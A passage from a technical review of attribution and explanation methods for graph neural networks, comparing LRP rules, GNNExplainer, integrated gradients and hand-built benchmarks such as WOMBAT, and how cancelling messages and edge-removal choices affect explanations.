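Here $z^+$ keeps only positive contributions and $z^-$ only negative ones. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives a positive-only rule. The ε rule adds a small number ε to the denominator of the basic rule, and ε absorbs part of the relevance.

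| Method | Neighbours 1 to 4, before the rotation | Neighbours 1 to 4, after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion | 1, 0.8, 0, 0 | 1, 0.8, 1.732, −1.732 |
| ε rule with ε = 0.2 | 0.9, 0.72, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.72, 1.559, −1.559 |
| Positive-only rule | 1, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.510, 0.408, 0.883, 0 |
| αβ rule with α = 2, β = −1 | undefined | 1.019, 0.815, 1.765, −1.8 |
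| GNNExplainer, ideal mask | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

The positive-only rule gives misleading scores, although they are the tidiest. Neighbour 4 gets zero both when it contributes nothing and when it lowers the logit by 1.732. That reduction shows up only in the other scores. The three positive contributions add up to 3.532, but the rule scales them down to total 1.8, so the scores of neighbours 1 and 2 fall by about half although their messages haven't changed. A reader would conclude that these two neighbours had become less important, but removing either one still lowers the logit by as much as before.

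The ε rule multiplies every score by the same factor here, 1.8/2.0, so it can't change their order. In a deeper network, each neuron has its own denominator, and the rule shrinks scores more at neurons with small sums, which can change the order.

Schnake and colleagues mostly use the γ rule, which replaces each weight $w$ by $w + \gamma\max(0,w)$ and so favours positive weights. It has no effect on the rotated messages, because the weight is positive for every neighbour and neighbour 4 counts against the class only because its message is negative. The rule suits inputs that have passed through ReLU, where a neighbour can count against the class only through a negative weight. If neighbours 1, 2 and 3 sent $(1,0)$, $(0.8,0)$ and $(1.732,0)$, neighbour 4 sent $(0,1.732)$, and the class weights were $(1,-1)$, the contributions would be the same as before. With γ = 1 the scores would then be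 0.675, 0.540, 1.169 and −0.585. A ranking by size would now select neighbours 3 and 1 instead of the cancelling pair, which is an improvement, and neighbour 4 would still have a visible negative score.

### When small denominators inflate scores

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, argue that the main weakness of LRP is division by small numbers. When a neuron's inputs nearly cancel, $\sum_k z_k$ is close to zero, and the basic rule can assign huge scores to those inputs even though the neuron barely fires. They show this with image classifiers. In one, a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds, the pixels the basic rule ranked highest had little to do with the digit.

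Under the basic rule, a small denominator does not by itself inflate the scores. If only two neighbours remain and they contribute 1.732 and −1.731, the logit is 0.001. The rule divides by 0.001 but also multiplies by a relevance of 0.001, so the scores are 1.732 and −1.731, exactly what the neighbours contributed. They are large compared with the output because the messages are large compared with their sum. The same holds in deeper ReLU networks without biases if every layer uses the basic rule. The relevance that reaches an active neuron is then the neuron's output times the gradient of the logit with respect to that output, and the output cancels the denominator.

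Scores become very large when the relevance doesn't shrink along with the sum. Starting from the probability of about 0.5 instead of the logit gives the same two neighbours scores of about 866 and −866. A bias can have the same effect. With a bias of 1, the neuron's output is 1.001, and a rule that leaves the bias out of the denominator, like Nyiri and Gibaru's printed formula, gives scores of about 1,734 and −1,733. Including the bias in the denominator removes the problem but assigns some relevance to the bias. The cause can't be determined from the pictures of digits, since noisy gradients would also produce scattered pixels.

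Nyiri and Gibaru's own method avoids the division by multiplying each contribution by the relevance and dividing by the number of inputs. For the rotated messages, this gives scores of 0.45, 0.36, 0.779 and −0.779. Their order is the same as under the basic rule, and they still change with the rotation.

The αβ rule has a different problem. In 2019, in one of the first attempts to explain GNNs, Baldassarre and Azizpour found it quite unstable for nonzero β when inputs or weights contained zeros, which is common when features encode categories. They give no measurements, but the four neighbours show how this can happen. Before the rotation there are no negative contributions, so the second fraction is 0/0. After a rotation of one degree, neighbour 4 contributes −0.035. As the only negative contributor, it receives the entire negative share, which is −1.8 with β = −1. Here the change in the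 explanation is an error, because the neighbour's score jumps by 1.8 while the effect of removing it changes by 0.035.

Baldassarre and Azizpour switched to an ε rule with ε = $10^{-16}$, and coded yes-or-no features as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 so that relevance could reach them. (The ε rule they print keeps only positive contributions. It couldn't have produced the negative scores in their figures, so the formula probably contains a misprint.)

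A stabiliser ε in the denominator can also hide cancellation. Schnake and colleagues' rule for GINs first assigns relevance to each entry of the summed vector, then splits it among the neighbours. In the original four messages, before rotation, the second entries are 0.5, −0.5, 2 and −2. Suppose the class weights were $(1,1)$, so that these entries counted. They sum to zero, so the summed entry gets no relevance, and with any ε the neighbours get none from it either. Neighbour 3 then scores zero, although removing it would lower the logit from 1.8 to −0.2 and change the predicted class. An implementation can avoid this by passing back the factor that multiplies each value, instead of the relevance itself, and dividing only where a rule requires it. Schnake and colleagues' implementation for GCNs does this.

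### Scoring walks through several layers

In a network with several layers, messages can cancel along different routes. Suppose that node $a$ reaches the target through $b$ and through $c$, and that ReLU leaves one hidden neuron active at $b$ and another at $c$. If one of these neurons counts for the class and the other against it, $a$ can contribute +1 by one route and −1 by the other. Its total score is zero, which correctly forecasts the effect of removing $a$ but hides the two routes. (In a linear GCN, all walks of this kind from one node have the same sign, because every route uses the same weight matrices.)

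GNN-LRP, Schnake and colleagues' method, scores each walk separately. It begins at the output and assigns relevance to a node in the top layer, keeping a separate value for each of that node's neurons. It then passes on only the part that came from one chosen neighbour, and repeats this down to the input. For a GCN, the step from node $K$ back to neuron $j$ of node $J$ is

$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\;R_{kL\ldots}$$

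where $\lambda_{JK}$ is the weight of the edge, $h_j$ the neuron's value and $w^{\wedge}$ a weight adjusted by the γ rule. Setting γ to zero gives a nested form of gradient × input, which Schnake and colleagues use as a baseline.

The score of a subgraph is the sum of the scores of all walks that stay inside it. In the four-neighbour example each walk is a single edge, so the basic rule correctly gives the subgraph with neighbours 3 and 4 a score of $1.732-1.732=0$. With the ReLU-style messages, the same pair would score 0.58 under γ = 1 and 0.88 under the positive-only rule. The rules that make individual scores less extreme are therefore worse at showing that a group's messages cancel.

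Despite this, the γ rule did better in practice. Schnake and colleagues added nodes to an empty graph in the order given by each explanation and averaged the network's output over the steps, so a higher score is better. On a GIN trained on synthetic graphs, GNN-LRP scored 3.92, GNNExplainer 3.81, the γ = 0 baseline 3.23 and a random order 1.39. On a GCN that classified the sentiment of sentences, GNNExplainer scored slightly higher than GNN-LRP, at 20.23 against 20.05. Schnake and colleagues attribute the baseline's weakness to biases and to gradients that become noisy in deep networks. Neither test cancelled messages on purpose, so they don't measure how often a subgraph score would mislead in the way the pair above does.

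The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, found a way to get the subgraph total without listing them. At each layer, their algorithm adds up the relevance from all nodes inside the subgraph before going further back:

$$r^{(l,m)} = \sum_{m'\in S} T^{\,l,m,m'}\, r^{(l+1,m')}$$

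where $S$ is the subgraph and $T$ holds the fractions from the LRP rule. The result is exact, and negative values cause no difficulty because the algorithm only rearranges a sum. For five-node subgraphs and a seven-layer GIN, adding up the walks took about 142 seconds, and the new algorithm took 9.8 milliseconds.

Negative values matter when searching for the highest-scoring walks rather than computing a total, because two negative factors multiply to a positive one. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, search for walks with the largest absolute scores until they have enough positive ones. This search follows individual neurons. Their version for whole nodes, AMP-ave, is approximate because it averages over each node's neurons. In a simulated epidemic with 1,000 people and a four-layer network, AMP-ave's five best walks included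 the true chain of infection 94% of the time. Both versions return only positive walks, so for a cancelling pair the reader would see the supporting route but not the opposing one.

He, Rafiey and colleagues propose a replacement they describe as exact. On a similar task, it recovered 99.07% of the infection paths, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave. The comparison used plain gradients, which are equivalent to the basic LRP rule. Xiong and colleagues had already reported that AMP-ave is inaccurate with that rule.

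The claim of exactness also seems too strong. The algorithm keeps only one route from each node to the output, the one with the largest total over everything that reaches the node. Suppose two sources reach a node and contribute 3 and 3 by one onward route, and 5 and −1 by another. The −1 cancels part of the 5, so the second route totals 4 and the algorithm keeps the first, which totals 6. It therefore misses the best single walk, which scores 5. Given the 99% figure, such cases were probably rare in the infection data or didn't affect the top path.

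### Why GNNExplainer drops opposing neighbours

Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph $G_S$ that shares the most information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is fixed for a trained network, so the task is to find the subgraph that gives the least uncertain prediction when it is the only input. There are too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer learns an edge mask that maximises the probability of the predicted class, with a penalty on the mask's size and an entropy penalty that discourages values near 0.5.

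This objective does not reward matching the original probability. Proposition 4.1 of He, Rafiey and colleagues shows that, for a linear one-layer network with two classes, the optimum therefore contains every edge with a positive contribution and no edge with a negative one. After the rotation, GNNExplainer should keep neighbours 1, 2 and 3, which together give a probability of 0.972, compared with 0.858 for the full graph. This set scores −0.196 on $\nu$, Liu and colleagues' measure of how well an explanation matches the full prediction, while neighbours 1 and 2 alone score 0.

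Before the rotation, neighbours 3 and 4 have no effect on the prediction, and only the size penalty pushes their masks to zero. The rotation changes the explanation from neighbours 1 and 2 to neighbours 1, 2 and 3, a Jaccard distance of 0.33, compared with 1 when neighbours are ranked by gradient size. However, this stability is partly spurious. GNNExplainer leaves out neighbour 4 both before the rotation, when it is irrelevant, and afterwards, when it opposes the prediction, and the mask looks the same in both cases.

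The explanation is also more sensitive to the rotation than it appears from the two endpoints alone. The ideal mask depends on the sign of a contribution and hardly on its size, so neighbour 3 enters the explanation as soon as its contribution exceeds the size penalty. With a penalty of 0.005, which He, Rafiey and colleagues used in one experiment, a turn of about one degree is enough, ignoring the entropy penalty. The two-edge gradient rankings start to change only at 24 degrees. A strict limit on the number of edges, as in Ying and colleagues' original formulation, would restore some dependence on size. With a limit of two, the optimum after the rotation is neighbours 1 and 3.

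Proposition 4.2 extends the argument to deeper networks, one edge at a time. The best mask value for an edge is 1 if increasing the value raises the logit over the whole range from 0 to 1, and 0 if increasing it lowers the logit throughout. So GNNExplainer follows the sign of the edge gradient, provided that the sign doesn't change within that range. Ying and colleagues had argued that gradient methods are unsuitable for graphs, partly because edges are either present or absent and the gradient may be large only over a tiny interval. Their own method, GNNExplainer, depends on much the same information, though it samples the gradient at many mask values instead of one.

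When a network uses one edge in several layers, the gradient can change sign as the edge's mask value changes. Suppose that an edge with mask value $\omega$ adds $3\omega-2.5\omega^2$ to the logit, where the squared term comes from a walk that crosses the edge twice. At full strength ($\omega=1$) the gradient is −2, which suggests dropping the edge, even though removing it entirely would lower the logit by 0.5. Without penalties, the best mask value is 0.6. The entropy penalty then pushes the mask towards 0 or 1, and He, Rafiey and colleagues show that the direction tends to depend on the first step of the optimisation.

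### Tests of the sign rule

He, Rafiey and colleagues tested the sign rule on graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which ten were red, ten blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear network learned to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. They compared GNNExplainer's masks with those of a baseline, Positive Gradients, which gives an edge 1 if its gradient is above a small threshold and 0 otherwise. The two methods' masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means that two masks are proportional. GNNExplainer gave about zero to both the neighbours of the opposing colour and the irrelevant grey ones.

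Running GNNExplainer again with the other class as the target, then subtracting the second mask from the first, recovers the opposing evidence. The result had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. For the rotated messages, this would give 1, 1, 1 and −1, showing that neighbour 4 had changed from irrelevant to opposing. It still wouldn't show how much each neighbour contributes, although its cosine similarity with the true contributions would be 0.95. A high cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that the sizes are right.

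With green nodes added as a third class, Positive Gradients matched GNNExplainer just as well, at 0.998, but the plain gradients no longer marked neighbours of other colours as negative. With three classes, the network can raise the logit for blue in response to a blue neighbour without lowering the logit for red. An explainer that uses only the red logit then gives the blue neighbour no negative score, even though that neighbour lowers the probability of red.

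In a four-layer network trained on simulated infections, the similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients fell to 0.847. This value is harder to interpret, because masks without negative values always have some similarity. If 72% of the edges had positive gradients, a mask that kept every edge would also score 0.85. For this reason, He, Rafiey and colleagues include full and random masks in their comparisons. On a two-layer GCN trained on Cora, the similarity was 0.957 for a single example.

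The condition in Proposition 4.2 was tested by lowering each edge's mask value from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recording whether the edge's gradient changed sign. The tests covered GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers, on eight datasets. The gradient changed sign for only a small percentage of edges when the networks classified nodes, but for almost all edges when they classified whole graphs. The proposition therefore gives little information about GNNExplainer on molecules, for example, even where its masks resemble Positive Gradients. Some of the networks had also learned very little, including three GATs for whole graphs that separated the classes no better than chance.

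The proofs mostly assume linear networks with two classes, sum aggregation and no biases, and they treat edges one at a time. To extend them to ReLU networks, He, Rafiey and colleagues assume that each neuron is active with the same probability, independently of the others, so that the network behaves like a linear one on average. But whether a neuron is active depends on the messages that reach it, and cancellation between those messages can switch it off.

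If the four rotated messages fed a ReLU neuron, its output would be 1.8. Removing neighbours 2 and 3 together would bring the sum to −0.732 and the output to zero, a drop of 1.8, although their scores add up to 2.532. If neighbour 4 contributed −4 instead of −1.732, the sum would be −0.468 and the output would be zero. Gradient × input and basic LRP would then give all four neighbours zero, and GNNExplainer, starting with every mask at 0.5, would get no gradient from this neuron. Of these methods, only occlusion would reveal the opposing neighbour, because removing it would raise the output from 0 to 3.532.

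## Redundant messages in models whose rule is known

When an explainer highlights unexpected atoms in a molecule, either the explainer has failed or the network has learned an unexpected rule. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by setting every weight by hand in 14 GNNs that each detect one chemical pattern, so they know which atoms a prediction depends on. They also built several versions of one of these networks that apply the same rule but pass different messages.

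### How the networks detect a pattern

The nodes are the atoms other than hydrogen, and the edges are the bonds. An atom's features mark its element and its number of attached hydrogens, and a bond's features mark its type. Each mark is a 1 in a list of zeros. The message from atom $i$ to atom $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i^\top W_{\text{from}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j^\top W_{\text{to}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(e_{ij}^\top W_e)$$

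where $x$ holds an atom's features, $e$ a bond's features, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. An entry of the message is nonzero only if the sender, the receiver and the bond all fit. The receiving atom sums its messages, adds a bias and applies ReLU. A negative bias lets the network count. With a bias of −3, for example, an entry becomes positive only if at least four neighbours send a 1.

Pattern 12 is a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to another non-hydrogen atom. One layer is enough to detect it, with one entry checking for the oxygen and another for the single bond. In acetaldehyde, a molecule with two carbons and an oxygen in a row, the middle carbon gets a 1 in both entries.

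The last step, the readout, turns the atoms' final vectors into one output. It first multiplies the entries of each atom's vector to get a product $p_i$, which is positive only if every check succeeded. Matuszek and colleagues tried two versions:

$$r_1 = \max_i p_i \qquad\qquad r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1-\prod_i \mathrm{ReLU}(1-p_i)\Big)$$

The first can take any positive value, while the second stops at 1.

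The 14 patterns come from a published list of 4,860 substructures. None of the 14 contains a ring, because ordinary message passing can't reliably detect rings. The largest network needs seven layers. With either readout, the networks made no errors on millions of real molecules, including ones that nearly match a pattern. However, only 24 molecules contained the rarest pattern.

### Scores under the two readouts

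Matuszek and colleagues count an atom as relevant if it belongs to any occurrence of the pattern. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant atom scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1, and giving every atom the same score gets 0.5. The table shows the means over the 14 patterns. Saliency is the size of the gradient with respect to an atom's features, and Shapley value sampling estimates a Shapley value for each feature.

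| Explainer | AUROC with $r_1$ | AUROC with $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

Saliency and gradient × input fail under $r_2$ because the output has levelled off. In acetaldehyde, the middle carbon's product is exactly 1, so the inner ReLU receives $1-1=0$, where standard software sets the derivative to zero. If the product is larger, the ReLU receives a negative number and the derivative is also zero. Every atom then scores zero, although removing any one of the three would change the output from 1 to 0. The axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues rule this out. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it also collects gradients at weaker versions of the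 input, where the output is still rising.

The first readout, $r_1$, causes a different error because its maximum passes gradients back only to the atom with the largest product. If a molecule contains the pattern twice, only one occurrence gets a score. For Pattern 10, a carbon with one hydrogen and three other neighbours, integrated gradients scored 0.870 with $r_1$ and 1.000 with $r_2$. Changing the readout from $r_1$ to $r_2$ therefore improved integrated gradients but made two other methods useless, although the messages were identical.

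GNNExplainer scored exactly 0.5 on every pattern except Pattern 12. A search through 50,000 settings on one positive molecule for Pattern 14 found none that worked. The counting steps are a likely cause, because GNNExplainer starts with masks near 0.5, so an entry that requires two neighbours receives too little input to become positive and passes back no gradient. Pattern 12 is the only one of the 14 that needs no counting. PGExplainer has a different problem. It scores an edge from the final vectors of the two atoms it joins, but in these networks most final vectors are zero, even for many atoms in the pattern, so PGExplainer can't tell their edges from irrelevant ones.

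Matuszek and colleagues also tested molecules without the pattern, where no atom's score should stand out. An explainer that always returns zeros would pass this test. Every explainer they tested this way passed, except for a single error by PGExplainer in 140,000 examples. They left out SubgraphX, which always returns a subgraph.

### Adding redundant messages

With $r_2$, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 test molecules that contained Pattern 12. Matuszek and colleagues then built a six-layer network for the same pattern. This network has an extra entry that is positive for every atom with a neighbour, so the entry carries almost no information. The four middle layers only copy the useful signals forward, but they multiply each copy by the neighbours' extra entries and sum the results. The size of the signals therefore depends on surrounding atoms that don't affect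 the decision.

In a simplified version, let $s$ stand for the central atom, $a$ for a neighbour that the rule requires and $b$ for an irrelevant neighbour, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The direct network computes $\min(1, sa)$ and the redundant one computes $\min(1, sa(a+b))$. The two agree for every combination of present and absent atoms. But integrated gradients scales all three values together from 0 to 1, and the networks differ in between. At 0.8, for example, the direct network outputs 0.64 and the redundant one outputs 1. As a result, integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to $s$, 0.5 to $a$ and 0 to $b$ in the direct network, but 0.333 to $s$, 0.5 to $a$ and 0.167 to $b$ in the redundant one.

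In the six-layer network, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules, down from 100%. The mean AUROC was still 0.97, so relevant atoms usually ranked above irrelevant ones. The share of perfect rankings fell more sharply partly because a single misplaced atom makes a ranking imperfect.

Integrated gradients also made errors in the original networks. For Pattern 4, it misranked atoms in 173 of 1,137 molecules. In the case that Matuszek and colleagues analyse, a nitrogen's fourth carbon neighbour is an extra methyl group (a carbon with three hydrogens). The network uses separate entries for nitrogens with three and with four carbon neighbours, and it detects the pattern with or without the methyl. But if the methyl is only partly present, neither set of entries works and the output drops to zero. Integrated gradients evaluates the network on such partly present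 atoms, and it gives the methyl a higher score than some atoms in the pattern.

PGExplainer's results also depended on how the network implements Pattern 12. With the original network, PGExplainer learned to detect only the double bond to oxygen, because carbons that pass this check nearly always pass the other one too. It therefore wrongly highlighted formyl anions, charged fragments in which the carbon has no other neighbour. With a two-layer version that combined both checks in a single entry on the carbon, PGExplainer ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule. With a three-layer version that passed this entry to the carbon's neighbours, it ranked the atoms perfectly in 5% of molecules, with a mean AUROC of 0.983.

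Even multiplying all of a GNN's weights by a constant can affect its explanations. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, built a GNN in which each node adopts the majority label of its neighbours. Rescaling the weights changes the predicted probabilities but not the predicted classes. On dense graphs, shrinking the weights greatly improved the explanations from LRP and from deconvolution, a modified gradient method. Nerini and colleagues attribute the poorer explanations at the original scale to scores too small for the computer to represent accurately. If one label leads by 20 neighbours, for instance, the slope of the final sigmoid is about $2\times10^{-9}$ with the original weights and 0.007 with weights a quarter as large.

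### Whether equal functions should get equal explanations

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks should receive identical attributions if their outputs are equal for all inputs. They call such networks functionally equivalent and the requirement implementation invariance. They reason that attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, a task that does not involve the steps in between. Training can also produce different weights that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point, and users would not want this to change the explanation. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) still treats implementation invariance as a standard axiom.

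They illustrate the condition with two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are equal everywhere. At $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ for both functions. If LRP leaves the bias out of the denominator, it gives the same values for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$.

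Methods that break the condition can be manipulated. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) modifies an image classifier by adding neurons whose contributions cancel out, so the classifier's function stays the same. The positive-only LRP rule then moves nearly all the attribution to parts of the image that cannot influence the output.

A counterargument is that networks with equal outputs can still respond differently when someone intervenes in them. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a lookup table with a shared rule for adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by $p$. Both give the same probabilities. For $p=5$, the table has 25 separate entries with four independent logit differences each, so editing it can change its predictions in 100 independent ways. Editing the shared rule can change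 them in only four, because any edit affects all 25 sums.

The simplified networks above differ in a similar way. When the signal from $a$ is halved, the direct network outputs 0.5 whether or not $b$ is present. The redundant network outputs 0.75 with $b$ and 0.25 without it, so $b$ now decides the prediction. An engineer who plans to shrink messages or remove layers would want to know this, and an explanation that gave $b$ a score of zero would not show it.

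However, it is hard to say what *the* mechanism of a network is. Lžičař obtained counts of both 100 and 4 from the same trained network, depending on which changes he allowed, and networks with random weights gave the same counts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a tiny network trained to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many parts of the network computed the answer on their own, and each part had several valid interpretations. Anyone who wants explanations to follow the mechanism must therefore specify which changes are allowed.

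Anyone who wants explanations to depend on the function a network computes must also choose the inputs on which two networks have to agree to count as equivalent. The two WOMBAT networks agree on real molecules but not on scaled-down ones, so they are not equivalent under Sundararajan and colleagues' definition. Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance but still explains them differently, because it evaluates them at inputs where their outputs differ. Shapley values computed by removing whole atoms would be 0.5 for $s$, 0.5 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ in both simplified networks.

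This also distinguishes the redundant messages from the rotated ones in Liu and colleagues' example. There, the rotation changed the effect of removing neighbour 3, which justified a change in its score. In the simplified networks here, removing $b$ has no effect in either version as long as the other atoms are at full strength. The score of 0.167 for $b$ is therefore an error for a chemist who asks which atoms make a molecule match the pattern. For the engineer, it is a crude sign of a real dependence, because it doesn't show that $b$ matters only when other signals are weak. WOMBAT's own scoring fits the chemist's reading, because it counts the same atoms as relevant however the network detects them.

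### Hand-built and trained networks

Matuszek and colleagues stress that their tests show that a failure can occur and help explain why, but don't show how often it occurs in trained GNNs. They also advise against using the scores to rank explainers. Their messages multiply sender, receiver and bond together, which most GNNs don't do, and the researchers built the six-layer network to mislead integrated gradients.

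They tried one more conventional design, a variant of GIN with hand-set weights that detects fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond. The mean AUROC ranged from 0.50 for PGExplainer to 0.79 for saliency. Of the 9,999 molecules, saliency ranked three perfectly and the other methods ranked none perfectly. One cause of the errors is that this network represents oxygen by a vector of zeros, which integrated gradients also uses for a missing atom. The oxygen is necessary because it receives the message that completes the pattern, but replacing its vector with zeros changes nothing. The near-perfect score of integrated gradients in the main test therefore doesn't carry over even to another hand-built network.

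Results from trained networks differ again. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) trained GINs to detect chemical patterns and scored the explanations atom by atom. When the pattern was present, saliency and integrated gradients both had a mean AUROC of 0.85, and GNNExplainer had 0.67. Saliency's score therefore did not collapse, and GNNExplainer did better than chance. When the pattern was absent, integrated gradients gave at least one atom an outlying score in about 61% of molecules on average. This failure never occurred in the main WOMBAT tests.

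Proszewska and colleagues also saw some explainers highlight atoms close to the pattern. They suggest that message passing may spread information among neighbours. Redundant messages would lead explainers to highlight these nearby atoms, but so would a network that had learned to use them.

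## Silencing a message compared with deleting its edge

The four-neighbour example used a network that adds up its messages with fixed weights, so there was only one way to remove a neighbour. In a GCN or a GAT, the weight of each message depends on which other edges exist, so silencing a neighbour's message differs from deleting its edge. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) define both operations in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* and show that the choice between them can determine which of two explanations looks better.

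### Two ways to remove an edge

Structural deletion removes the edge from the graph and recomputes everything that depends on it, including degrees and attention weights. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero, so the edge still counts in the degrees and attention weights.

Suppose a node has three neighbours, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and weights each message by one over the number of neighbours, so each has a weight of 1/3. Deleting the edges from $a$ and $b$ leaves $c$ as the only neighbour and raises the weight of its message to 1. Suppressing the messages from $a$ and $b$ instead keeps that weight at 1/3. If $c$'s message at full weight puts the predicted class ahead by 3, the class leads by 3 after deletion and by 1 after suppression, although neither result includes anything from $a$ or $b$.

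Attention has a similar effect. In the earlier GAT example, deleting the edge from $u$ raises the node's own weight from 0.24 to 0.73 and the weight of $w$ from 0.09 to 0.27. Suppressing $u$'s message leaves both weights unchanged, so two thirds of the attention goes to a vector of zeros and the total signal shrinks.

The distinction also matters for messages that cancel. In Liu and colleagues' example, neighbours 3 and 4 send opposite messages, and removing both leaves the logit at 1.8. If the network averaged the four messages instead of summing them, the logit would be 0.45. Suppressing messages 3 and 4 would not change it, but deleting their edges would leave only two messages to average, doubling the logit to 0.9 and raising the probability from 0.61 to 0.71. In a network that averages, a cancelling pair therefore dilutes the other messages, an effect that can be detected by deletion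 but not by suppression.

### When the two interventions agree

Di Mauro and colleagues write the aggregated vector at node $v$ as

$$a_v = \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{c_{uv}(E)\, m_{uv} : (u,v)\in E\}\big)$$

where $E$ is the set of edges, $m_{uv}$ the message from $u$ to $v$, and $c_{uv}(E)$ its weight, which may depend on the other edges and on the node vectors. Their Proposition 1 gives two conditions that together make deletion and suppression equivalent. The aggregation must absorb zeros, meaning that extra zero messages never change its result. The weights must also be edge-set free, meaning that removing some edges never changes the weights of the rest. If every layer meets both conditions and the output depends only on the final node vectors, the two interventions give the same output for any graph, any network weights and any set of removed edges.

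The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Both interventions start from the same node features. If the node vectors agree before a layer, the remaining messages agree too, and so do their weights, because the weights don't depend on the removed edges. Suppression also adds zeros to the aggregation, but these have no effect. The node vectors therefore agree after the layer, and the argument repeats up to the output.

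A GIN meets both conditions because it uses a plain sum. A GCN and a GAT fail the second condition. A mean fails to absorb zeros because each zero message still counts in the denominator. A maximum also fails when all the remaining messages are negative, because a zero would then be the largest. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, multiplying each message by the number of neighbours and then taking the mean violates both conditions, but the two violations cancel out and the result is a plain sum.

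To show that violations can matter, Di Mauro and colleagues tested untrained networks on a small irregular graph. For every possible set of edges, they compared silencing the messages with deleting the edges, and they recorded the largest difference in a logit. GATv2 is a later version of GAT, and GraphSAGE is an architecture that can aggregate by sum or mean.

| Network | Absorbs zeros | Weights edge-set free | Largest logit gap |
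|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE with sum | yes | yes | 0 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE with mean | no | yes | 0.410 |

The two GraphSAGE networks had identical weights, so the gap of 0.410 comes from the aggregation alone. These figures are worst cases for random weights on one graph and don't measure the gap in a trained network.

### The gap comes from the surviving messages

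For a layer that sums weighted messages, Proposition 2 gives the exact difference between the two interventions at node $v$ in the first layer, where $U$ is the set of removed edges:

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U)-c_{uv}(E)\big]\,m_{uv}$$

The sum includes only the remaining edges because the removed messages contribute nothing under either intervention, since deletion takes them out of the sum and suppression sets them to zero. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, the gap is $(1-1/3)$ times $c$'s message. Later layers have no such simple formula because the node vectors, and therefore the messages, already differ between the two interventions.

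A large change in the weights doesn't guarantee a large gap. If the weights of two surviving messages, 1 and −1, both rise by 2, the weights change by 4 in total, but the gap is zero because the effects cancel. If the weight of a single surviving message of 1 rises by 1, the gap is 1. Counting the degrees that a deletion changes is therefore not enough to predict how far the two interventions will differ.

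The formula also implies that in a GCN, deleting an edge can affect nodes one step beyond the reach of any message sent along it. Suppose that in the first example, $u$ also has a link to a fourth paper, $x$. In a one-layer GCN, $x$'s message can't reach $v$, so suppressing the messages on that link has no effect on $v$. But deleting the link lowers $u$'s degree, which raises the weight of $u$'s message to $v$ from 0.33 to 0.41. An explainer that scores only the edges along which messages reach $v$ would leave this link out, which is correct for suppression but not for deletion.

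### Which intervention the usual tools apply

Researchers often use whichever intervention their software implements. In PyTorch Geometric, a common library for building GNNs, *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing* contains a function that multiplies each finished message by its edge's mask value, so a value of zero suppresses the message and leaves the edge in place. The description of the library's fidelity score, in *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, refers to removing the explanation "from the entire graph", but the underlying code runs the network with masks. Debian's *explainer.py*, a packaged copy of the file that does this, passes the original list of edges to the network unchanged. For a GCN, the resulting score therefore does not measure the effect of deleting edges.

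*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) provided earlier evidence that the method of removal matters. It scored explanations by how well the selected edges alone preserved the prediction, and compared "hard" selection, which removes the other edges from the graph, with "soft" selection, which gives them a weight of zero. The three best-scoring methods differed between hard and soft selection on five of six datasets.

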